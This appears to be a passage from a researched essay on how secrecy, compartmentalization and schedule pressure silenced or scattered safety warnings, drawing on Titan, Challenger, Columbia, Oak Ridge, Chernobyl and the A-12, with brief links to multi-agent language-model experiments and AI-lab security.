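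In *Psychological Safety*, Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. They distinguished psychological safety, which concerns whether people expect others to give them the benefit of the doubt, from trust, which concerns whether they give it to others. The State of Michigan's *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered*, which summarized their results, lists support from colleagues and a clear understanding of one's job among the things that might help to build psychological safety.

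Even a large number of correlations is weak evidence about causes. A supportive leader may make people willing to admit errors, but a team that has handled errors well may also come to see its leader as supportive. Personality matters too. Frazier and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which employees who habitually took the initiative felt safer, even after allowing for their views of their leaders. *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* examined 217 studies and found that all used self-reports and none observed behaviour.

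A better test would randomly assign some managers to invite and reward objections, then compare how often their employees and other managers' employees reported a real or planted fault. It would also have to track what happened to the reports, because even an employee who feels safe speaking up may be talking to a manager who has already decided.

### OceanGate's Titan

The submersible Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. Its operator, OceanGate, was a private company whose work was not classified. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) lists eight primary causes. Most concern the design, testing and care of the carbon-fibre hull, but one is that OceanGate used firings and the threat of firing to deter employees and contractors from raising safety concerns.

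In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected Titan's first hull and objected to the plans for testing it with people inside. Stockton Rush, the chief executive, fired him soon after a meeting about his concerns. Lochridge complained of retaliation to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. OceanGate then sued him, alleging among other things that he had broken an intellectual property agreement by sharing confidential information with OSHA.

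The OSHA investigator had a backlog of cases and never began investigating. He had emailed the Coast Guard about the complaint, but forensic specialists later found that the email never reached its recipient. In December 2018 Lochridge withdrew the complaint, citing the emotional toll of the legal battle. The board later recommended a new agreement between OSHA and the Coast Guard on whistleblower investigations, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025).

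Lochridge spoke up, so his case mainly shows what can happen to someone who does. The evidence about silence concerns the people who stayed. The investigators concluded, in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*, that employees feared a reputation for being troublesome would damage their careers at OceanGate and in the wider submersible industry. In 2022 a contractor raised concerns about the navigation system and a loud bang that passengers had heard inside Titan as it neared the surface. A director told her she had a "bad attitude", and the company sent her home before her contract ended.

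Firing Lochridge did not silence everyone at OceanGate. In the spring of 2019 the director of engineering refused to approve dives to the Titanic, and Rush scheduled more tests. A pilot soon found a crack in the hull, and OceanGate took the hull out of service. The Titan had a different hull when it imploded four years later, so Lochridge had not predicted that particular failure, but he had objected to a way of testing that put people at risk. It is hard to know how many others noticed a danger and kept quiet, because much of what investigators learned about the staff's fears came from witnesses who spoke after the deaths, when the consequences of silence were much clearer.

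### What secrecy adds

Researchers have measured little of this inside closed programs. Fewer than 5% of the studies in the review of psychological safety measures sampled military or paramilitary groups, so researchers have to infer the effects of secrecy mostly from the rules and from individual cases.

Secrecy leaves a doubter with fewer people to consult. At a conference in February 2018, submersible specialists shared their worries about OceanGate, and more than 20 later signed a letter urging its chief executive, Stockton Rush, to follow established safety practices. Rush went ahead after receiving the letter, but the specialists had been able to find one another. An engineer in a classified program cannot describe a secret design at a conference, so it is harder for her to find out whether others share her doubts or whether she is wrong.

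Secrecy may also distort employees' beliefs about the risks of speaking up. If employees aren't allowed to discuss how an earlier complaint ended, a rumour that the complainant suffered for it can survive even if managers listened and changed the plan. This is an inference from Morrison and Milliken's theory. Secrecy can hide real retaliation just as easily.

The penalties are heavier too. OceanGate could sue Lochridge but could not imprison him. In the United States, the Espionage Act makes it a crime to give national defence information to anyone not entitled to receive it, with a maximum sentence of ten years for each offence. The Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. The Atomic Energy Act has separate penalties for disclosing nuclear weapons design information. AI company employees who do no classified work are instead constrained mainly by their contracts.

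Long before any prosecution, an employee can lose the security clearance that the job requires, and with it the chance of similar work elsewhere. Courts and appeal boards have limited power to help. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. A 2012 presidential directive, PPD-19, forbade agencies to use clearance decisions to retaliate against lawful whistleblowers, and Congress put similar protection into law in 2014. An employee who relies on these protections may still spend a long time away from the work while an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, examines the case.

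Cleared employees have lawful ways to report a danger. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most civilian federal employees outside the intelligence agencies, and it allows them to report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, among other things. The Act does not protect employees who make classified information public. They have to take it to an authorized recipient, such as an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal employees. They can also take it to Congress under narrower conditions.

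Intelligence employees and contractors have a separate route under a 1998 law. As originally passed, the law gave an inspector general 14 days to decide whether a complaint was credible, and the agency head seven more days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. An employee whose complaint was not forwarded could contact the committees directly, but first had to tell the agency head and follow instructions on how to do so securely. The agency head would therefore know about the complaint before Congress did. The 1998 law did not prohibit retaliation against people who used this route.

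These routes work better for an employee who finds a falsified test result, and can point to a violation, than for an engineer who thinks a lawful, authorized test is too dangerous. She may have only a technical judgment that her superiors have heard and disagree with. The 1998 law covers serious problems and violations in intelligence activities but excludes differences of opinion about public policy. The 1989 Act is broader, but she would still need reasonable grounds to believe that the danger was substantial and specific, which may be impossible to establish early in a new technology's development. A formal dissent channel can let her object without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

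## Schedule pressure and accepted anomalies: the Challenger decision

Roger Boisjoly worked on seals at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets. On 27 January 1986 he told his managers and NASA that he thought it would be too cold to launch Challenger the next morning. He could not name a rule that the launch would break, and his superiors soon rejected his judgment. Most of what is known about the decision comes from the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, which reproduces long stretches of testimony from people on both sides of the argument.

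### The joint and its seals

Each booster was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Where two segments met, the lip of one fitted into a slot in the other, and two rubber O-rings closed the gap. Putty kept the hot gas away from the rings. At ignition, rising pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it. The secondary ring was the backup.

In a 1977 test, pressure made the joint open slightly when the design required it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters, wanted a redesign. In a 1979 memorandum that he wrote for his branch chief, he called Thiokol's view of the joint "completely unacceptable". Thiokol did not believe the movement would cause serious trouble, and the design stayed.

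In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as a part that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's requirements did not allow such a part, so officials waived them in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several of the managers involved still believed that the secondary ring would work in all but exceptional cases.

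Cold made the O-rings stiffer and slower to move. Boisjoly compared a cold ring to a brick pushed into a crack, and a warm one to a sponge. In early 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates, then moved the plates apart to mimic the joint opening at ignition. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In flight, the secondary ring had a good chance of sealing only in the first 0.17 seconds.

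### How damage became acceptable

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to reach the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, the gas burned 0.053 inches off one ring, and the damage was not mentioned in the readiness review for the next flight. After two more rings eroded in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal, and NASA kept flying on the basis of that margin of about 5%.

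One of the safety checks was making the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they leaked. Higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and hot gas could then shoot through them at the primary ring. In the joints around the nozzle, the Rogers Commission found damage on 12% of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, 56% at 100 and 88% at 200. Thiokol and NASA knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure because at a lower one the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing.

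In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F, the coldest so far, and soot got past the primary ring in two of the joints between segments. On a flight that April, the primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed. It eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the secondary ring eroded too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which required the problem to be resolved or explained before the shuttle could fly. He then waived it for each of the next six flights, on the grounds that a stronger leak test had dealt with the cause.

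Boisjoly warned Thiokol's head of engineering in July 1985 that the same failure in a joint between segments could kill a crew. Thiokol set up a task force, but its members could not get other departments to help. Bob Ebeling, a manager who worked with them, began an October report with the word "HELP!" Managers from Thiokol and Marshall had meanwhile told NASA headquarters that the seals needed urgent work and that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime. In December, before anyone had fixed the problem, Thiokol proposed closing it in Marshall's tracking system. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, told the Commission that he did so because he was asked to. The problem was listed as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger flew. Mulloy later called the closure a mistake.

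Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, likened NASA's acceptance of anomalies to Russian roulette, because the agency took each safe flight as a reason to relax its standards a little. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

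The 24 flights before Challenger could hardly settle which group was right. Even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. A better estimate would have had to come from tests and the behaviour of individual parts, but NASA had resisted that kind of analysis. "Statistics don't count for anything," its former head of reliability said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

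### What the schedule did

NASA had once planned to fly the shuttle every week. By 1985 it had reduced the goal to 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine missions in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986. The Rogers Commission concluded that even nine had strained the program. Spare parts were short, crews were losing training time, and some contract employees at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. On 6 January 1986, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned liftoff.

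Part of the pressure came from the country's reliance on the shuttle as its main way of reaching space, for military as well as civilian payloads. In a recommendation reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the Commission said this dependence had created a "relentless pressure" to fly more often. Grounding the shuttle to redesign a joint would have stopped most American launches, and no manager at NASA or Thiokol proposed it.

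It is harder to show that the schedule decided what happened on 27 January. NASA had called off a launch that day because of crosswinds. Its managers could evidently accept a delay when a written limit required one, but no written limit covered the temperature of the seals.

### The night of 27 January

The forecast for launch time the next morning was about 26°F. Ebeling called the engineers together in the afternoon, and by 8:45 that evening, Eastern time, people in Utah, at Marshall and at Kennedy Space Center in Florida were on a conference call. Thiokol's engineers went through their charts, some of them handwritten. Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, presented their recommendation not to launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. When Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, for his view, Kilminster supported the engineers.

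Mulloy did not accept their reasoning. He later said he had argued that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Kilminster then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues.

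The Thiokol caucus lasted about thirty minutes. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, walked up to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint for them again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both engineers stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers agreed to recommend launching. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

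Thiokol's managers supported the launch on the grounds that the primary O-ring could lose three times as much rubber as it ever had and still seal, and that the secondary O-ring would seal if the primary did not. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had officially stopped relying on the secondary O-ring three years earlier.

When Kilminster read the new recommendation, Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody answered. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, kept arguing with the NASA managers there and told them he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

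At about 11:30 Mulloy and Reinartz called Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager and the next person up the chain. They told him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. They did not tell him about the seals, which Mulloy considered a matter for his own level, and one that he and Thiokol had settled. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the senior official responsible for the launch, knew that Thiokol had objected. Reinartz had told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that some people at Thiokol had been worried and that everyone now agreed.

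The booster joints were at about 31°F when Challenger lifted off. The seals failed in the joint between the two lowest segments of the right booster, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight.

### From proving safety to proving danger

Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund told the Rogers Commission that before the Challenger launch, he and his colleagues had instead found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail, and could not. Boisjoly noticed this reversal during the call, but Lund did not notice it until days later.

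The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak, because doubt will delay a launch if launching requires evidence of safety, but not if delaying requires evidence of danger. When Thiokol's managers came back on the line, they said that temperature was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and they recommended launching.

The engineers could not have met the new standard either. The two boosters had six joints between segments, and only one failed. As Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly, a proof that cold seals fail would have been wrong about the other five.

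Mulloy had some reason to press Thiokol. The 53°F limit was the temperature of the coldest previous flight, and even McDonald could see why NASA questioned it. Mulloy also knew of two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F. But those tests used a laboratory device that did not reproduce a real joint, and nobody on the call required him to prove that a real joint would behave the same way. McDonald could not understand how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, which he had understood to be the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for.

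### Why the charts persuaded no one

NASA officials later said they rejected the engineers' data because it "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. They had a point, because someone on the call observed that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the 53°F flight was blacker and covered much more of the joint, which suggested that cold made the leaks worse. When asked to quantify the risk, he said he couldn't.

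The participants compared only the flights with damaged seals, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The pattern appears when flights with undamaged seals are included. The table shows the number of flights with heat damage to the seals between segments, based on the Rogers Commission's record of each flight.

| Joint temperature at launch | All 24 earlier flights | The last 15, with the stronger leak test |
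| --- | --- | --- |
| 63°F or below | 4 of 4 damaged | 4 of 4 damaged |
| 66°F or above | 3 of 20 damaged | 2 of 11 damaged |

The right-hand column matters because all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the leak-test pressure in these joints, and that alone could have explained the damage. It does not seem to. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 15 flights would all be among the six damaged ones is about 1 in 90. This is a rough figure, since anyone drawing the line at 65°F today has already seen the results. (The 20 warmer flights also include one whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.)

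In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley published a fuller analysis of 23 of the flights. They fitted a curve relating temperature to seal damage and combined it with estimates of how damage could lead to disaster. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic seal failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. The 13% is much less certain than the existence of a temperature effect, because they had to extend the curve 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight and already knew that the launch had ended in disaster.

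Even a correct chart might not have stopped the launch, because Marshall was asking for proof that the flight would fail, and a flight with a 13% chance of disaster will probably succeed.

### Three explanations

Esser and Lindoerfer (1989) coded statements in the Commission's report as fitting or contradicting Janis's model of groupthink. The share that fitted the model rose in the last 24 hours before launch. Hardy's remark put pressure on dissenters, Reinartz took silence for agreement, and the people who knew of the objection kept it from Aldrich, all of which are symptoms of groupthink. Ebeling agreed with Boisjoly but did not confront the managers that night, and he said ten years later that he should have done more, according to the Online Ethics Center.

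But the people on the call were hardly a close-knit group. They belonged to a contractor and its customer, sat in three different states, and argued for more than two hours. The engineers still disagreed with the majority when they were overruled. Esser and Lindoerfer also relied on a report by investigators who were looking for flaws in the decision, which would tend to produce more statements that fit the theory.

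The Commission mainly blamed managers. It found that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the advice of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarizes the Commission's view that managers at both organizations knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The private caucus is strong evidence for this account. Thiokol also stood to lose a contract, and Boisjoly had warned the previous summer that NASA might take its business elsewhere.

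This account explains the last few hours better than the years before them. Thiokol's managers had at first backed their engineers. Hardy consulted several of his technical advisers during the caucus, and he said none of them disagreed with his reading of the data. Engineers had also written many of the earlier justifications for flying with damaged seals. Mason denied that NASA's comments had affected him much, though he had a strong motive to say so.

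The sociologist Diane Vaughan re-examined the history in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident and discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that the managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives or broken NASA's rules. She attributed the decision to the *normalization of deviance*, the gradual acceptance of anomalies that people once treated as danger signs. Each time a seal came back damaged, engineers and managers analysed it, found a reason to tolerate it, and came to expect that amount of damage.

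Much of the record supports her. Marshall did not count erosion as an anomaly in its reports to Aldrich's office, so those reports did not track it from flight to flight. An 18-page analysis of the cold flight of January 1985 had shrunk to one page by the time it reached the top-level review, and that page did not mention temperature. Mulloy's decision not to tell Aldrich about the seals also makes more sense if he thought of them as a familiar problem.

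The main difficulty for Vaughan's account is that some people never accepted the damage. Ray objected in the 1970s, and by late 1985 Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors. The rule of flying within past experience, which had justified many earlier launches, should also have ruled this one out, because no shuttle had flown at anything like 31°F. Normalization explains why the seals caused so little alarm at Marshall, but explaining the reversal on the final night also requires the shifted burden of proof and Thiokol's anxiety to satisfy its customer. Groupthink adds less to the explanation than any of these factors.

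### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The tank was not supposed to shed foam, but it had done so on most flights for which there were pictures, and NASA had come to treat the damage as something to repair between missions. Three months before Columbia's launch, foam from the same part of the tank on another flight had struck a booster, and NASA had kept flying.

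*On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* recounts that in 1988 the head of NASA's mission-safety office and some of the astronauts were already worried about damage to the tiles that shielded the shuttle from heat during re-entry. The foam that led to the loss of Columbia hit a different part of the heat shield, the panels along the front edge of the wing.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, possibly from military satellites, but managers did not pursue the requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had before the Challenger launch. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote but never sent an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible.

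Within 17 years, therefore, NASA had again accepted damage and reversed the burden of proof, although it had studied the first accident closely. This time, no one at NASA overruled a recommendation to stop, because the engineers were asking for information and did not know how bad the damage was. The Board's report is not an independent test of Vaughan's theory, because she advised the Board while it was writing.

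### An open program

The shuttle's boosters were not secret, although some flights carried secret military payloads, including the cold-weather launch of January 1985, and the House Committee on Science and Technology could hold its own inquiry after the accident. Even so, John Young, chief of the astronaut office, called the O-ring "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

Aldrich told the Rogers Commission that he could have learned of the seal problem in several ways before the night before the launch. Marshall and NASA headquarters had reviewed the seals together in the summer of 1985 without involving his office. Marshall had also ordered new booster casings to test a better joint, but the budget for them went straight to headquarters. If it had passed through his office, he said, he would have known something was wrong.

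## Compartmentalization: when no one holds all the facts

Nobody meant to hide the seal problem from Aldrich when the budget request bypassed his office, but a compartmentalized program creates such gaps in knowledge on purpose. Some dangers become visible only when someone puts several facts together, and until then nobody can tell who needs to know those facts. Even if everyone in the program is honest and willing to speak, a warning can fail because no one knows enough to recognize the danger.

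### How quickly the odds fall

Suppose one team knows that a cooling pump sometimes stops for a few seconds, and another knows that the tank will burst if its cooling stops even briefly. Neither fact is alarming alone. More generally, suppose only someone who knows *k* facts can see a hazard, and each fact is independently equally likely to be in any of *m* sealed compartments. Each of the other *k* − 1 facts then has a 1/*m* chance of being in the same compartment as the first, so the chance that one compartment holds them all is 1/*m*^(*k*−1). With five compartments, that is 20% for two facts and 4% for three.

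The calculation assumes that facts are distributed among compartments independently, that each fact is held in only one compartment, that nobody has access to more than one compartment, and that anyone who holds all the facts will recognize the danger. Real programs depart from all of these assumptions. If one of the five compartments holds 60% of the facts and the others hold 10% each, the chance that a single compartment holds all the relevant facts rises to 40% for two facts and 22% for three. Facts about one component also tend to stay with the team that builds it, so the formula underestimates the chance that one team has all the facts about a faulty valve, for example. The formula is more accurate for dangers that arise where two teams' work meets.

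Directors and inspectors may have access to every compartment, but they have less time for each one and often get only summaries. The last assumption makes the formula's result too optimistic, because people can have all the facts and still fail to connect them.

### When people can talk freely

An obvious remedy is to bring people from different compartments together. Psychologists have tested something similar with *hidden profiles*, tasks in which a group can identify the best choice only if its members share what each alone knows.

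Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and B and C had four of each. In some groups, every member read the full descriptions. In others, the researchers divided the facts among the members so that A looked worse to each of them than he was. In one version, each member read only two of A's good points and all four of his bad ones, but all four of B's good points and only one of his bad ones. Together, the four members still had the full descriptions.

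When everyone had all the facts, 83% of the 18 groups chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups when the facts were divided. The students knew that their colleagues might have different information and were free to share their own. In the version described above, discussion made matters worse, raising the share of students who preferred B from 61% to 75%. All seven groups that chose A despite the divided facts started with at least two members who favoured him.

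Stasser and Titus offered two reasons. People tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up, even if nobody is hiding anything. If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, the group will hear a fact known to all of them 76% of the time and a fact known to only one of them 30% of the time.

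The result has held up. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that groups that pooled more of their unique information also made better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56. In an experiment described in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, most groups still chose the inferior option even when members had common goals and financial incentives.

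Researchers design these tasks so that the shared facts mislead, which makes the failure rate a poor guide to ordinary meetings, where many decisions come out the same whether or not people pool everything they know. The tasks are a better guide to safety decisions in which the reassuring facts are widely known and the worrying ones are scattered.

The order of discussion also matters. Nicholson and colleagues describe a study in which 40% of groups found the best answer when they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they began with preferences. Making clear which member knew what also helped. A compartmentalized program may have trouble doing this, because a list of who knows what would also be useful to a spy.

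Groups of AI agents have also done poorly when no member holds all the facts. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave 65 hidden-profile tasks to 15 language models. Single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time, but groups with divided facts were right only 30.1% of the time after discussion, and larger groups did worse. On three of the tasks, human groups scored 38.5% after discussion, while people who had all the facts scored 60.4%. The agents did not know that their information differed, and the models are no longer the most capable available. Simple communication rules improved the agents' results substantially, so a program that relied on such agents would need to design how they share information.

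### Uranium at Oak Ridge

The wartime plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the kind of uranium that could fuel a bomb. Most of the workers there did not know what it was for. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos and decades later a member of the Challenger commission, described what happened next in a 1975 lecture.

Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, went to Oak Ridge to help measure the uranium's purity. He saw workers wheeling around a large bottle of uranium solution and asked whether they planned to handle the purified material the same way, and they said yes. According to Feynman, the Army officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had reasoned that the plant was safe because it would never have that much in one place.

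They did not know that water slows neutrons down, or that slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. By modern figures, a bare sphere of highly enriched uranium metal needs about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, but less than one kilogram of uranium-235 can sustain one when dissolved in water. The reaction would release a burst of radiation that could kill anyone nearby, though it would not cause an atomic explosion.

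This is the model's simplest case, in which each of two sites has one fact. Staff at Los Alamos knew about slow neutrons, and staff at Oak Ridge knew how they stored and moved the uranium. The officers would have been better off knowing nothing about bombs, because they took reassurance from the one figure they had.

Los Alamos calculated safe quantities and sent Feynman to inspect the plant. He recalled that Segrè had noticed a stack of boxes in one room but had missed another stack on the other side of the same wall. Oppenheimer had told Feynman to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there understood the danger. Feynman explained how neutrons behaved, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

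Feynman was a famous storyteller recalling events from thirty years before, so the dialogue deserves less trust than the outline. No one can know whether an accident would have happened without Segrè's visit, but the hazard was real. In June 1958, at one of the same Oak Ridge plants, enriched uranium solution ran into a drum that workers thought was collecting only water. It started a chain reaction, and eight people received significant doses of radiation. The industry understood the danger well by then, but the workers did not know what was in the pipe.

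### The Soviet reactor's shutdown defect

Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 during a safety test. It was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and boiling water to carry away heat. To shut it down in an emergency, operators lowered neutron-absorbing rods into the core. Most rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When a fully raised rod came down, its graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the emergency shutdown could briefly speed up the reaction there.

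According to INSAG-7, a 1992 report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), this defect came to light in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, and the chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about it and said he would change the design. He made no such changes, and the precautions he recommended never entered the plants' operating instructions. Many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur. This history is more complicated than the one often given in accounts of the accident, which say that the authorities kept the defect from the operators. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* states that operators did not know the test could bring the reactor into an explosive condition.

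So the warning reached other plants, but not in a form that governed what people did in the control room. The designer knew about the defect in the rods and did not fix it, so that failure was mainly one of judgment. Compartmentalization explains more about a second danger. The rules required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. Operators thought this limit was meant to help them keep power evenly spread. They did not know that having too few rods in the core also made the reactor more prone to a runaway increase in power. The equipment that calculated the number of rods was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. On the night of the accident, the operators broke the limit, probably without knowing the current number.

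The operators had a rule but did not know the most important reason for it. People under pressure are more likely to bend a rule that seems to exist for convenience than one they know protects their lives. Oppenheimer therefore seems wise to have insisted that Oak Ridge's staff understand the danger, and not just receive a list of safe quantities.

Secrecy also misled the first outside investigation. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed a series of violations by the operators and did not mention the defect in the rods. The IAEA's advisers found their account plausible and largely repeated it. Western analysts later suggested that the shutdown itself had added to the surge, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. One supposed violation, running the reactor at very low power, had broken no rule. INSAG-7 still faulted the operators for changing the test as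 they went along, and accepted that nobody may ever know for certain whether the rods were what finally destroyed the reactor.

### The Navy's A-12

The A-12 was a stealth attack aircraft that McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were developing for the US Navy. According to an account posted by The Black Vault, an archive of government documents, it was a special access program from the start, which meant tighter controls than ordinary classification. The case shows how a closed program handles bad news, but its decisions were mainly about money and included no safety decision like Challenger's.

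On 26 April 1990 Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, told Congress that the Navy's A-12 aircraft would fly by early 1991 and that development would stay within the contract's price ceiling. On 31 May the Navy took up a $1.2 billion option to produce six of the aircraft, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. The next day the contractors told the Navy that the first flight would slip significantly, that they could not absorb the overrun and that the aircraft would miss some of its specifications, according to *Navy's A-12 Avenger*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Pentagon cancelled the program in January 1991, after spending about $3 billion, by GAO's count.

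Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer, led the inquiry into why Cheney had not known. He found that the contractors had seen growing problems with cost and schedule but had not told the Navy in good time. But according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, the Navy had cost reports from the contractors that pointed to a probable overrun of $1 billion, and its program manager and the contractors relied on optimistic recovery plans instead. Abba (2026), who was the Pentagon's senior analyst of contract performance at the time, calls the revelation "seemingly sudden" in *The A-12 Cost Overrun*.

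Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* lists excessive secrecy among the causes of the failure, alongside overconfident contractors and officials who did not want to make trouble. A Pentagon analyst had detected a possible overrun well before Cheney's testimony, and someone filed away a report on the aircraft's problems and forgot it. Secrecy probably reduced the number of people who could ask awkward questions, but people with the clearance and skill to read the crucial figures already had them. Compartmentalization was at most a contributing cause, and a program manager with the same incentives could have hidden the same figures in an unclassified program.

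### What compartments protect

Secret programs use compartments to limit how much one spy or careless talker can give away. The Manhattan Project had good reason to worry about leaks. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 typewritten pages on the bomb, which by common estimates sped up the Soviet program by one to two years.

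Ord also estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programs between about two months and two years after each breakthrough. The two-month figure fits the MAUD report, Britain's study of whether a bomb was possible, which was finished in July 1941. John Cairncross, a minister's private secretary, sent Moscow a summary that September. The two-year figure depends on what counts as a breakthrough. The Soviets learned in March 1943 that plutonium could fuel a bomb, two years after American chemists first isolated it but nearly three years after physicists had worked out that it should.

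Ord concludes that an AI laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would still have little lead time over its rivals, so it could not leave safety research until the end. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including many foreign sympathizers, and that he is guessing that spying will remain so effective. The leaks also do not prove that compartments were useless, since that depends on how much more the spies would have taken without them.

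The earlier model, with five compartments and three facts, can show part of the trade-off. Suppose a program either keeps each fact in one compartment or gives it to two, chosen at random. The spies are in different compartments and send everything to the same reader.

| Chance that all three facts come together | Each fact in one compartment | Each fact in two compartments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In at least one compartment | 4% | 31% |
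| In the hands of one spy | 0.8% | 6% |
| In the hands of three spies' common reader | 22% | 73% |

Compartments work well against a single spy but less well against a network, because the network's controllers can combine information that the program's own staff are not allowed to combine. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb program, could do this, and in 1944 he described reviewing about 3,000 pages of recent intelligence material. Sharing information more widely helps staff notice dangers, but if there are several spies, it also helps whoever reads their combined reports.

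Secrecy sometimes delayed a program's own scientists more than its rivals. Britain sent the MAUD report to the United States, where Lyman Briggs, who ran the small early American program, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The Australian physicist Mark Oliphant eventually flew over to find out why nobody had replied. Ord notes that the Soviets got a summary of the report at about the same time as the American scientists learned its results, and perhaps slightly earlier.

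### Groves, Oppenheimer and the colloquium

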